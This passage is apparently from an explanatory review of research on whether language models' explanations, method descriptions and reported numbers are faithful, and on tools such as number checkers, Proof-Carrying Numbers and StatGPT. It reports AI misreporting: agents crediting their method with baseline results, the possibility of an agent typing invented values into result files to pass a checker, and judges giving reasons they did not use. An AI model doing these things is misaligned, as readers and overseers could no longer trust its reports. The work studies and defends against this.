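In a summary for general readers with the same title, Mayne illustrates the task with a 60-year-old man whose systolic blood pressure is 135. The model rates him as high risk for heart disease, but would rate him as low risk if his blood pressure were 110 or less. If a doctor asks what would have to be different for the model to rate him as low risk, "110" is the most informative answer. "80" is also true, but the doctor would learn little from it about where the model's threshold is. "130" is false, and a doctor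 who believed it might prescribe a drug to lower the man's blood pressure slightly, after which the model would still rate him as high risk.

To find where each model's prediction changed, the researchers built three small tables containing every possible combination of a few features. The income table, for example, combined 80 ages with 24 levels of education to give 1,920 people, one per row. Seven models made a prediction for every row. The researchers then asked each model to change each row so that its prediction would flip, and entered the changed row in a new conversation to check whether the prediction flipped.

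When the request said nothing about the size of the change, the models usually named a change that worked but was too large to be informative. OpenAI's o3 always named a change that worked, but in the heart disease table it overshot the smallest such change by half the width of the dataset on average. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the table, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46 percent of cases. Across all models and tables, only 2.89 percent of answers named the smallest change that would have worked.

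When the researchers also asked for the smallest change, the models tended to suggest changes too small to flip the prediction. In the income table, the share of changes that flipped it fell from 97 percent to 36 percent. The models named a smallest working change in 14.9 percent of cases, and no model did so in more than 32 percent of cases on any table.

A shifting line between predictions doesn't seem to explain most of the failures. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, its predictions varied only near the line, and 91.4 percent of the changes that had failed still failed under all 50 wordings. Difficulty working out which change was smallest may have held back some models, but o3 and the two DeepSeek models almost always identified the closest of four alternatives in a separate test.

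In 30 examples of one DeepSeek model's written reasoning, the model compared the sizes of possible changes correctly but never worked out what it would itself predict for the changed house. It often wrote as if another model had made the prediction. When the researchers told it to predict its own answers step by step, its success rate rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent, and many of those predictions were wrong.

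Mayne suggests that training does little to make models learn about their own behaviour, because it rewards them for predicting text about the world and not for predicting how they would answer a different question in another conversation. He is less sure this holds for recent training on long tasks, where a model might benefit from knowing what it can and can't do. The seven models in the study all date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better, though the strongest of the seven did only slightly better than the weakest.

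### Reasons for a grade

Companies and schools also use language models as judges, for instance to mark an essay out of six and write a paragraph of reasons for the mark. *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025) measured how similar models' reasons were to those of human markers. Such a comparison can help explain why people and models give different scores, but it can't show whether the reasons produced the score, because a model could grade an essay on its length and still give the reasons an experienced teacher would give.

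Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, tested whether the evidence a model cites is linked to the grade it gives. Nine open models read transcripts of 15-minute segments of primary school maths lessons and graded the teacher's feedback from 1 to 7. In response to a separate prompt, each model listed the ten sentences that mattered most. The researchers deleted these one by one and had the same model grade the transcript again. The grade should have changed if it was based on those sentences.

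It changed very little. After all ten deletions, average grades had fallen by between 0.03 and 0.39 points. For three of the models, the researchers also deleted random sentences of similar length:

| Model | After removing the ten chosen sentences | After removing ten random sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 0.39 points lower | 0.04 points higher |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 points lower | 0.08 points higher |
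| Mistral Small | 0.03 points lower | 0.02 points lower |

The sentences Qwen and Llama picked out clearly had some influence, but not enough to account for a grade on a seven-point scale. These averages may understate the influence, because removing an example of good feedback should lower the grade while removing a bad one should raise it, and the changes partly cancel out. A long transcript also contains plenty of other evidence, so a model could reach the same grade without the removed sentences.

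Bueno and colleagues compared the models' lists with sentences chosen by SHAP and concluded that SHAP is much more faithful. However, they calculated the SHAP values on smaller models trained for this task, not on the language models. Deleting the SHAP sentences shifted the smaller models' grades by at most 0.33 points, which is no more than the largest shift above. Better evidence comes from deleting the SHAP sentences before the language models graded the transcript. Removing just the top sentence often changed the grade substantially. The language models' own lists shared only one or two sentences in ten with the SHAP lists, so the models may have left out sentences that influenced their grades.

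The ratings also reflected little judgement to explain. The best language model was off from the expert's rating by 1.02 points on average, while giving every lesson the same middling grade would have been off by 0.96.

A language model acting as a judge can change its reasons without changing its decision. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models choose the better of two summaries. In most tests, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, so they were similar in quality. The researchers then added labels saying that a language model had written one and an older program the other, and sometimes swapped the labels.

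When the verdict stayed the same, the explanations still changed a good deal. Different wording doesn't always mean a different reason, so the direction of the change is more informative. About 43 percent of Mistral's explanations and 25 to 35 percent of Llama's leaned towards the description on the label, compared with at most about 10 percent for the other three models. For Mistral and Llama at least, part of the explanation seems to have come from the label rather than the summaries.

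Judges changed their verdicts less often when they had to write notes before scoring. In one version, the judge first wrote notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, with quotations. It then had to use those notes, which it could not change, to give each summary scores from 0 to 5. The researchers showed the judges false labels and then revealed the true ones. Judges who had given a verdict straight away reversed or changed it in 76 to 85 percent of cases, compared with 5 to 22 percent for those who had written notes first.

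Tapwal and colleagues give no margins of error. The judges with notes also declared far more ties, which may explain part of their stability, though a tie was usually the sensible verdict on two paraphrases. The result also doesn't prove that the notes determined the scores. A verdict that follows the label can't be based only on the text, but a judge can ignore the label and still give reasons it didn't use.

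### How the positive and negative results fit together

The two studies led by Mayne are compatible because they tested for very different amounts of knowledge. One finds that explanations reveal how models decide, and the other finds that models don't know where their decisions change. Suppose a model flags any customer with three or more complaints as likely to leave, and explains that complaints were the main factor. An observer who reads the explanation will correctly predict that the model flags a customer with six complaints and doesn't flag one with none. The explanation doesn't help with customers who have two or three complaints, because it gives the right feature and direction but not the threshold.

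That kind of partial knowledge helped in the 2026 study, which sorted numbers such as age and blood pressure into broad bands and asked an observer only to choose between two answers. In the 2025 study, a model had to find the right combination among more than a thousand, and an answer one step short of the line counted as a failure.

Other models' explanations were nearly as useful as a model's own, so self-explanations seem to work mainly because models share knowledge and tend to use familiar features in familiar ways. If so, a description of how people generally assess heart disease will also fairly describe how the model did it. Explanations should be less accurate when the model departs from what it would normally recommend, as GPT-5.2 did in the dilemma, or when common knowledge offers little guidance, as with the patterns of points that Claude had to label. Nobody has tested this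 idea directly.

Differences between the models only partly explain the differing results. AlMarri et al. and Tapwal et al. used models with at most nine billion parameters, far smaller than most of those in the 2026 study. But Claude Opus 4.6 was a leading commercial model when it failed to state a fitting rule for 14 of 20 simple patterns.

For the customer with the 70 percent score, the explanation "she has complained twice" is useful evidence that complaints matter to the model, but much weaker evidence that one fewer complaint would have put her below 50 percent. These studies don't support a claim as precise as "complaints made up 40 percent of the decision", although researchers have begun to train models to report such weights.

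The company also can't tell from an average gain whether this particular explanation is misleading. Mayne and colleagues say their measure is unsuitable on its own where safety depends on the worst case. In early experiments, they found that explanations helped observers more when the model said it was confident in its answer. Confidence might eventually help to sort good explanations from bad, but so far this is only a correlation, and the model also reports the confidence figure itself.

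## How can a reported number be checked against its source?

Most figures in tables and reports have a source outside the model, such as a results file, a database or the other cells of the same table. If a model writes that 60.0% of customers overall are satisfied, a reader can compare the figure with its source without knowing how the model produced it. A risk score that a model assigns has no such source, so nobody can look up whether it is right. The simplest checks of a sourced figure need only the document itself, and better ones use the files behind it. Some developers have built software that checks each figure before displaying it, or that takes the figure straight from a database.

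### Checking the numbers against each other

Scientists had tools for checking reported statistics long before people used LLMs to produce tables. One of them, statcheck, recalculates each p-value in a paper from the test statistic reported beside it. For the ten-point gap between the survey's two regions, the test statistic is z ≈ 1.42, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. If a summary reports "z = 1.42, p = 0.04", a reader can tell that at least one of the two numbers is wrong without seeing any survey data. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recount that statcheck's developers ran it on roughly 250,000 p-values from psychology and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers, mostly from accidental errors by human authors.

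Tables are harder to check because authors compress them. A regression table might contain the entry "−0.18** (.1)", with a footnote defining the number in brackets as a standard error and two asterisks as p < 0.01. *Extraction of tabulated statistical results with tableParser* (Böschen, 2026) describes software that decodes such entries and recalculates the p-values. Here it divides the coefficient by its standard error, which gives −0.18/0.1 = −1.8. If there were no real effect, a value at least this far from zero would occur about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.0719). The printed numbers therefore do not support the significance level marked by the asterisks.

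Such a mismatch is a reason to look again, but it doesn't prove an error. A printed standard error of 0.1 could have been rounded from anything between 0.05 and 0.15. If the unrounded value were 0.06, the ratio would be −3, the p-value would be about 0.003, and the asterisks would be right. The calculation also assumes a large sample. Researchers who run many tests often adjust their p-values upwards, which can create a mismatch without any error, so tableParser prints a warning if the footnotes mention an adjustment. tableParser can't extract footnotes from PDF files, so it often can't determine what the asterisks in those files mean. Böschen demonstrates the software on example tables and warns that real ones can be much more complicated.

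The GRIM test checks whether a reported mean is possible given the number of responses. Suppose a model reports that 20 customers rated a service from 1 to 5, in whole numbers, and that the mean rating was 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but 20 × 3.47 is 69.4. A total of 69 would give a mean of 3.45 and a total of 70 would give 3.50, so no set of 20 ratings has a mean of 3.47. The test doesn't show which figure is wrong. The model may have copied the mean from another question, or the number of respondents may be wrong.

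GRIM becomes less useful as the sample grows. With 20 respondents, possible means are 0.05 apart, so an invented mean with two decimal places has a one in five chance of passing. With 100 or more respondents, every mean with two decimal places is possible, so none can fail the test. The same reasoning applies to percentages. An overall satisfaction of 60.2% among the survey's 200 respondents would require 120.4 satisfied people, which is impossible. But the wrong figure, 60.0%, would require exactly 120, so it passes.

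A reader can still catch that error by recalculating the share from the counts, but only because the model printed the counts. The three percentages are consistent with one another, so they would not have revealed the error on their own.

A report can be internally consistent and still describe the wrong experiment. If an agent credits its new method with the baseline's mean, test statistic and p-value, the three numbers will still agree with each other. Readers of journal articles can usually check only for this kind of consistency, because they don't have the files from the original analysis. Agents that run code often leave such files, so a reader can check the reported numbers against them.

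### Searching the files for the value

The obvious next step is to search the result files for the reported number. A simple search for the characters "60.0" would miss a result that the program saved as 0.6 or 0.59987, so a useful search has to allow for rounding and percentages. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use this rule:

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ

Here v is the number in the paper, d is its number of decimal places and u is a value in the files. λ is normally 1, but for a percentage it can also be 100. For 60.0%, d is 1, so λu and v may differ by at most 0.05. With λ = 100, a saved value of 0.59987 becomes 59.987 and matches, but 0.610 becomes 61.0, which is too far from 60.0.

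This search found a match for every number that the human annotators had traced to the right result. It also matched 87 percent of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95 percent in the other, so it was almost useless for finding errors. Most unsupported numbers in these papers were misattributed, so the search was bound to find them in the files.

Finding a reported number somewhere in the result files can be weak evidence that it comes from the result described. About 99 percent of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers occur somewhere in its result files, but a stricter check could tie only 14 percent to the result that the paper described.

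### Matching the words as well as the digits

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels on the matching entries, to tell right matches from wrong ones. It doesn't use a language model, so it gives the same verdict every time, and anyone can see which entry it relied on.

The checker first collects the numbers in the paper and their context. For a number in a sentence, the context is the surrounding 160 characters. For a number in a table, it is the row label, column header and caption. The checker then collects the numbers in the agent's result files and logs, with their labels and file names. It ignores the agent's code, notes and paper, because a number the agent typed into a document isn't evidence that an experiment produced it. An early version included the finished paper among the sources by mistake, so a number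 could serve as its own evidence. The researchers noticed this while labelling the first sample and corrected it.

For each number, the checker finds every entry that matches by the rounding rule, leaving out bulk data such as long lists of measurements. It then scores how many words the context and the entry share:

s = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

C is the set of meaningful words in the context, and E is the set of words in the entry's labels. The numerator counts the words in both sets. The denominator grows with the total number of words, which stops an entry from scoring well just because it has a long, general label. The checker keeps the entry with the highest score.

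Suppose the script for the survey saved 0.600 under "regional average satisfied" and 0.610 under "overall satisfied share", and the context of the model's 60.0% contains twelve meaningful words, including "overall" and "satisfied". Only the first entry matches the number. It shares one word with the context, and the entry and context together contain 14 different words, so the score is 1/(√14 × √12), or 0.077. If the model had written 61.0%, the matching entry would have shared two words and scored 2/(√13 × √12), or 0.160. The checker requires a score of at least 0.12, so it would reject the incorrect 60.0% but pass 61.0%, the correct figure, to the next step.

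Word overlap is a crude measure of meaning. If one of the twelve words had been "regional", the wrong entry would also have scored 0.160. A high score can also be a coincidence, especially in a file with many similar numbers under similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the scoring with decoys, which are slightly altered versions of the reported number. It changes the last digit by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in each direction, which usually gives ten decoys, and scores each in the same context. It then calculates

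p = (1 + number of decoys that score at least as high) / (1 + number of decoys)

and requires p to be no more than 0.1. With ten decoys, the real number has to beat all of them, which gives 1/11, or about 0.09. If even one decoy does as well, p rises to 2/11, or about 0.18, and the number fails.

For 60.0%, the decoys run from 59.0% to 61.0%. The correct figure happens to be 61.0%, so that decoy matches the entry for all customers and scores 0.160. The checker would therefore reject 60.0% even if the context contained the word "regional". This is lucky, because if the correct figure had been 61.5%, no decoy would have matched it and 60.0% could have passed.

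Alfaqeeh and colleagues illustrate the method with two numbers from the agents' papers. One paper reported that half-chain entropy rose to 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, and the better match was labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits" and had a value of 0.87487. It scored 0.38, higher than any decoy, so the checker certified the number. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder. This value matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored 0.11, so the checker did not certify the number. The human annotators agreed with both verdicts, although the second number's score was only 0.01 below the threshold.

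### How well the checker works

The checker certified 85 of the 211 results that the human annotators had labelled. The annotators had traced 78 of those 85 (92 percent) to the right source. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 84 and 97 percent. The researchers fixed the thresholds before labelling anything, so they couldn't have adjusted the thresholds to fit the answers.

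The next table shows what each part of the checker contributes. The last column gives the share of deliberately altered numbers that each version would have certified.

| Rule | Numbers certified | Traced by annotators | Altered numbers certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value occurs anywhere | 208 | 158 (76%) | 87.4% |
| The same, without bulk data | 206 | 158 (77%) | 71.7% |
| The words also match | 103 | 95 (92%) | 18.9% |
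| The number also beats the decoys | 85 | 78 (92%) | 1.3% |

Comparing the words accounts for the whole improvement on the agents' real numbers. On those numbers, the decoys don't make the certified ones any more reliable, and they leave 17 correct ones uncertified. Few of the numbers in this sample appeared to be invented, so the decoys had little to catch. The decoys help when an agent makes up a number. A version that compared only words would certify an invented number nearly one time in five, while the full checker would do so about one time in 77 (last column).

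A user might instead ask another language model to check the numbers. The researchers tried this with Claude Opus 5.5, giving it the annotators' written guide, the passage from the paper and the three closest entries. It recognised 95 percent of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with the checker's seven. The annotators had found that all 19 were attributed to the wrong source, so the model was weakest at detecting misattribution, the most important error for the check to catch.

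Of the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, the checker and the model both accepted 52, and the annotators had traced 51 of those. When the model accepted a number that the checker had not certified, it was right 80 percent of the time. That is reliable enough to help a person decide what to look at first, but not for a final verdict.

The researchers also tried replacing the count of shared words with sentence embeddings, which represent a text's general meaning as a list of numbers. Tuned to the same precision, this version certified 21 numbers, compared with 57 for the original. Labels in result files are often strings such as "rel_l2_std", where the last three letters distinguish a standard deviation from a mean. A method that compares meanings can easily miss that difference.

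Certification shows that a number belongs to a recorded result, but the result itself may still be worthless. A checker could correctly tie the effect in the meta-analysis to the script's output, even though the agent had written some of the inputs itself. The agent also produces the results files, so if it typed an invented value into one under a suitable label, the checker could not detect it.

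### Why an uncertified number may be correct

The checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers, after weighting for how the researchers chose the sample. Its output does not distinguish the other two-thirds from misattributed numbers. Of the 126 labelled numbers it did not certify, the annotators had traced 80 to the right result, so treating every uncertified number as false would have meant rejecting those 80 to catch 46 unsupported ones.

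The annotators had traced 75 percent of the labelled numbers to their sources, including 92 percent of those the checker certified and 63 percent of those it did not. Certification is therefore strong evidence that a number can be traced, but a missing certificate is only weak evidence that it can't.

The researchers looked at 37 traceable numbers that the checker had missed. In 13 cases, it found the right entry but the score fell just below the threshold, usually because the sentence reported several results and many of its words were unrelated to the one being checked. In six cases, decoys scored equally well because the files contained dense grids of similar results. In the other 18, a different entry scored higher, often a log line or one with a very general label. Most of these problems come from how the agent wrote and filed its results and are unrelated to whether the number was right.

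Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend that people review the uncertified numbers, and that agents save results under descriptive labels and insert them into the report automatically instead of retyping them. They expect automatic insertion to prevent most of the misattribution they saw. That may be optimistic, because an agent can still insert the wrong result. The mistake would be easier to find, though, since the report's source would contain the result's label.

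### Letting software handle the digits

Three designs apply the same idea to answers in a chat or on a data website. They differ in how much they let the model write.

| Design | What the model writes | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic references | A reference to a table cell | Shows the value in that cell |
| Proof-Carrying Numbers | A number with an identifier | Compares the number with a stored value and marks the result |
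| StatGPT | A query to a database | Runs the query and returns the published figure |

With symbolic references, a model describing the survey would write a reference to the cell for the North's share, and the software would replace it with 65.0%. The model doesn't write the digits, so it can't miscopy them, and a reader can follow the reference to the cell. SymGen, a method from 2024, mixes ordinary text with such references. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) acknowledges that this makes answers easier to validate by hand but objects that it doesn't guarantee them, since an invented number can still appear in text that looks properly structured. The model can also choose the wrong cell. If, in a sentence about all customers, it refers to the average of the regions, the software will insert 60.0%.

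### Proof-Carrying Numbers

In *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, Solatorio of the World Bank proposes that the model should continue to write numbers but that the software displaying the answer should check each one. The paper points out that even a model given the right data may round the figures, merge them or restate them in a way that changes their meaning. A link to the source doesn't prevent this, because a model can cite the right page and still give the wrong number. Knowing that a model is accurate on average doesn't help much either, since a reader needs to know whether the particular number on the screen is right.

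In this system, every figure that the database sends to the model comes with an identifier. The software stores what the figure measures, the country or other entity, the period, the value and the unit. The model has to attach the identifier whenever it uses the figure. Before the answer appears, the software looks up the identifier and compares the model's number with the stored value. It adds a check mark if they agree and a warning if they don't. A number without an identifier appears unmarked, and the reader should treat it as unverified.

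The provider of the data decides how close the two numbers must be. In one demonstration, a user asks about economic growth in the Philippines in 2024. The database returns 5.69201612823412 percent and the model writes 5.69%. The rule requires an exact match, so the software displays a warning, even though almost anyone would consider the answer correct. It would have passed under a rule that allowed rounding to two decimal places. Another rule allows a margin of error if the sentence includes a word such as "about". With a margin of 5 percent, "about 5.5%" would pass but "5.5%" would not.

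A loose rule can approve the kind of error the system is meant to prevent. Solatorio introduces the problem with a model that reports growth of 6% when the official figure is 5.7%, but a rule that rounds to whole numbers would mark that 6% as verified. As written, the rule rounds both numbers before comparing them, so a whole-number version would also pass 6.4%, since both 6.4 and 5.7 round to 6. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker avoids this by testing whether the stored value rounds to the number exactly as it appears in the paper.

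The main guarantee is that a number gets a check mark only if it matches the stored value behind its identifier. The display software adds the marks, so a model can't add one by writing "verified" or typing a tick. If the model leaves out the identifier or makes one up, the number stays unverified. The check takes very little time, and the World Bank has released free software for it, including a version for its own Data360 statistics.

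But the software compares only the two values and doesn't check the sentence around them. If the model attaches the identifier for the Philippines in 2024 to a sentence about Vietnam in 2023, the number still gets a check mark as long as the values match. In the customer survey, 61.0% of all customers are satisfied and the regional average is 60.0%. If the model writes that 60.0% of customers overall are satisfied, the software displays a warning when the attached identifier is for all customers, but approves the number when the identifier is for the regional average. A reader can find the mistake by opening the details behind the check mark, but has little reason to open them when the number has been approved.

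The system also can't yet verify numbers that the model calculates from other numbers. A summary might say that the North is ten percentage points ahead, or that satisfaction is 15.4% lower in the South. Neither figure is in the table, so neither has an identifier. Solatorio suggests that later versions could repeat simple calculations on verified values. Until then, the comparisons that make a summary useful will appear without a mark, as will any numbers whose identifiers the model left out. Early experiments suggest that models attach identifiers reasonably often, but Solatorio gives no rate and calls for further tests, including studies of how people interpret the marks.

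### StatGPT

StatGPT, the International Monetary Fund's tool, relies even less on its language model. The model turns a user's question into a query, and a statistical agency's database runs the query and returns the figure. According to Research Live, the queries use SDMX, a standard format for exchanging official statistics. Nellis, who helped test AI search tools for the Market Research Society, told the outlet that this suits language models because they are good at translating ordinary language into computer code.

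Tebrake says that the design produces "no hallucinations", and Tebrake and colleagues say that it returns the exact published figure every time. This claim is reasonable for the digits, and the design is a considerable improvement on general-purpose tools that produced plausible but wrong figures in the IMF's tests. But the claim holds only for figures that come straight from the database. A model that then puts them into a paragraph could still misquote them, so something like the World Bank's check would be useful at that stage.

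Retrieving a figure from the database also doesn't guarantee that the query was the right one. In a presentation, Tebrake listed 20 possible sources for the request "I would like debt to GDP indicators for the G7", including two IMF datasets, the World Bank, Eurostat and several national statistics offices. These sources may define debt differently or have updated their figures at different times. If a user wants gross debt and the model queries net debt, StatGPT will return the exact published figure for the wrong measure.

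The IMF's *Stat GPT generative AI and SDMX* (2025) describes separate components for writing queries, answering general questions and finding available datasets. Tebrake and colleagues want agencies to describe their data in more detail, so that a query can identify one series without ambiguity. Conversable Economist's *StatGPT the dangers of asking AI about statistics* (2026) explains their advice for people using ordinary chatbots, which is to start with the general subject, move on to a particular dataset and only then ask for the figure. This lets the user notice a wrong dataset before seeing a number from it, but the chatbot still supplies the figure.

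StatGPT can answer only from databases it is connected to. When Research Live reported on the Market Research Society's trial, the tool had no connection to the UK's Office for National Statistics or the UK Data Service, although both offered data in the right format. It therefore couldn't have used either to look up the 1973 quarterly growth figures that most of the other tools got wrong.

It also couldn't help with a company's private survey, but the company could use the same design with its own database. To find overall satisfaction, the model would write a query and the database would do the arithmetic. If the model wrote a query for the plain average of the regions, the database would calculate it without raising an error. But someone who can read the query could see which calculation produced the number.

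## How can a method explanation be tested?

A correct 61.0% would pass a check against the source whether the model had pooled the counts (divided all satisfied customers by all respondents), weighted the percentages or remembered a similar table, so the check can't show which method the model used. To test the model's explanation of its method, a user needs to see how it handles other tables, and a researcher may also need to look inside the network.

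### Repeating the calculation and changing the table

The quickest check is to carry out the stated method and compare the result with the model's. In the survey, the two results differed, so the model had either used another method or made a mistake while pooling the counts, but the check could not show which. Even if the results had matched, the model could have used a different method that gave the same answer.

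A better check uses a table for which the rival methods give different results. Suppose the user doubles the North to 240 respondents, of whom 156 are satisfied, and leaves the South at 44 out of 80. The regional shares are still 65.0% and 55.0%, so their plain average is still 60.0%, but the pooled rate becomes 200/320 = 62.5%. The user should ask about the new table in a new conversation, because the model could copy its earlier answer in the old one.

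If the model answers 60.0% again, it almost certainly averaged the percentages. To reach 60.0% through a pooling error, it would now have to leave out eight satisfied customers (giving 192/320), compared with two the first time.

An answer of 62.5% is harder to interpret. The model probably pooled the counts this time, but it may have used a different method in the first run. Each run involves random draws, so one may begin by adding up the customers and the next by adding the two percentages. The new table may also affect the choice of method, since 240 and 80 are more obviously unequal than 120 and 80.

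Repeating the test helps. Suppose the user runs each table 20 times, and the model answers 60.0% in 15 of the runs on each. In that case, the model usually averages the percentages, and it very likely did so to get the original 60.0%. If 60.0% never appears again, the original answer remains unexplained. Repeated runs show only what the model tends to do, so the user can only infer how it produced the original answer.

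No table can show which of two mathematically equivalent methods a model used. Weighting the percentages gives 0.75 × 65.0 + 0.25 × 55.0 = 62.5, the same as pooling, and the two methods will give the same result on every other table. A reader of the survey has little reason to care which one the model used. But the same limit means that no set of sums could show that Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 is false, unless its own method made different mistakes from the school method.

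### Asking the model again

Many users will test an explanation by asking the model for a second one. In the same conversation, the model can restate the first explanation because it is part of the input. In a new conversation, the model has no record of the first run. Sarkar calls explanations "outputs like any other". Two matching explanations therefore show that the model explains such results consistently, but not that the explanation is true. Haiku, for example, could repeatedly say that it carried the 1 when it had not.

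Conflicting explanations are more informative than consistent ones. If the model's first explanation is that it pooled the counts and a later one is that it got the same number by averaging, at least one of them is wrong.

*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) treats consistency and accuracy as separate properties. The researchers asked models to name the three factors that had most influenced a decision, and compared 13 ways of asking. When the models could use their own words, their lists varied widely between queries. Making them choose from a fixed list cut a measure of this instability from 0.929 to 0.235 on one task and from 0.858 to 0.240 on another. The researchers adopted the fixed list because it gave repeatable answers, but they warn that repeatability is no evidence that the named factors drove the decision.

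### Removing the factors an explanation names

Pawar and colleagues tested this by changing the inputs. In one task, a model read an invented client profile with 18 features and recommended one of 13 financial advisers. In the other, it scored a prompt's risk from 1 to 5. They counted a factor as necessary to the extent that changing it changed the output, and as sufficient to the extent that the output stayed the same when they kept that factor and removed the other changeable ones. They used 100 cases per task and tested five recent models, one of them at four levels of reasoning effort.

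| | Adviser recommendation | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between stated order and necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation between stated order and sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
| Lists that omitted a factor more necessary than one they included | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| Lists that omitted a factor more sufficient than one they included | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The lists contained some real information, but most of the lists for advisers left out a factor that mattered more than one they named. Omission rates were lower for risk scores partly because each prompt contained only three or four risk factors and the model named three.

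Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) used an older form of this test in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They reasoned that if a model calls certain words important for its prediction, it should not be able to make the prediction without them. No type of explanation was reliable in every case. When the models judged the sentiment of a text, the most faithful type differed between Llama 2, Mistral and Falcon. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) similarly tests concepts rather than words, comparing those that most affect a model's answers with those its explanations mention.

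An explanation can be true even if the output stays the same when a reason it cites is removed. Suppose a customer's two complaints together, or her expiring contract alone, would be enough for a 70 percent risk score. Removing either the complaints or the contract leaves the score at 70 percent, though both were real reasons. A test of sufficiency would show that both matter, because the score stays at 70 percent when only one of them remains.

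The result also depends on how the researchers change the input, because a real reason can seem to have no effect if the change is too mild. When Pawar and colleagues replaced the passage for the top-ranked risk with another expression of the same risk, the score changed in about 31 percent of trials. When they used a contrasting passage instead, it changed in about 71 percent.

When a model's output is a number, researchers can measure how much it changes as well as whether it changes. *SAE-Audit* (2026) had two language models estimate the sample size of clinical trials from their protocols and quote up to five passages as evidence. It then measured how much the estimates changed when the cited passages were removed and when only those passages were kept. A simpler check, covering this task and a second one, found that 16 to 19 percent of the models' quotations did not appear in the protocol.

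Researchers can also add something to the input, as in the tests with hints, and see whether the explanation mentions it. If they count only omissions, a model can score well by mentioning everything. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, avoid this by correlating whether the addition changed the answer with whether the explanation mentioned it, across many cases. A model then scores well only if it also leaves out additions that had no effect. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) bases a training reward on this idea. A model trained this way may learn to report the sort of words researchers insert without reporting other influences more often.

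Finally, the model can propose the change itself. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models edit a text just enough to reverse their own prediction, then classify the edited text. If the prediction flips, the edit probably touched something the model relied on, though a drastic rewrite would also flip it. Larger models succeeded more often, by about 12 percentage points for each doubling in size. When the models first identified the key evidence, their edits were smaller and closer to what people would have changed, which made the explanations more plausible. But these edits did not flip the prediction more reliably, and often did so less, so the explanations were no more faithful.

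### Changing the written steps

When a model reasons in text before it answers, researchers can alter that reasoning instead of the input. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, reworded it, inserted a mistake or replaced all of it with dots. Parcalabescu and Frank illustrate the inserted mistake with the factorial of 3. The model writes 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, the researchers change the 6 to 8, and the model still gives 6 as its final answer. Under this test, the reasoning counts as unfaithful because the answer did not depend on it.

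That verdict assumes that the model needed the written steps. But a model that can multiply three small numbers without them may ignore an obvious error, as a careful person would. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that written reasoning improved accuracy only slightly in the original experiments, so the model may often have answered from the question alone. If the model had changed its answer to 8, that would show it used the written steps, but not how it would have found the 6 without interference.

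Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, make the related objection that a fact deleted from the text remains in the model's parameters and can still affect its answer. They therefore used a technique called unlearning, which adjusts the parameters, to make one sentence of the reasoning much less likely, then asked the question again without written reasoning. If the answer changes while answers to unrelated questions stay the same, the model was probably relying on what that sentence described.

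Unlearning at least one step changed the answer in 22 to 71 percent of cases across four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake did. The researchers included only questions that a model answered the same way with and without written reasoning, because otherwise they could not assume that it used the same process both times.

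Tutek and colleagues see three possible reasons for an unchanged answer: the unlearning failed to remove the relevant knowledge, the model had another valid route to the answer, or the explanation was false. An unchanged answer is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't use a step, though a changed answer is good evidence that it did. They also asked people to rate how well each step supported the answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with the measured effect of unlearning the step, so reading the steps closely would not have revealed which ones mattered.

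The method is hard to apply to the survey because, to test "65.0 + 55.0 = 120", researchers would have to remove that sum from the model without damaging its other arithmetic. Tutek and colleagues chose questions about facts partly because arithmetic is harder to unlearn.

### Comparing what the answer and the explanation draw on

Parcalabescu and Frank developed a measure, CC-SHAP, that doesn't require altering the input in a meaningful way. It uses SHAP values to estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and how much it contributed to the explanation. It then scales each set of values so that only the proportions matter. The score is the cosine similarity of the two sets, which is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. It can also be negative.

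Suppose the survey answer of 60.0% draws equally on the two percentages and not at all on the four counts. If the explanation about pooling draws only on the counts, the score is 0, and the explanation is suspect. If it takes a quarter of its weight from each percentage and an eighth from each count, the score is

(0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25) / (√0.5 × √0.1875) = 0.82

That is high for an explanation that describes the wrong method. Conversely, a true explanation may draw on words in the prompt that had no part in the calculation, because it has to be written in sentences.

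CC-SHAP also measures only which inputs the model used, not what it did with them. A model could average 78/120 and 44/80 but claim to have pooled the counts. Both methods use the same four counts, so the false explanation could still score well.

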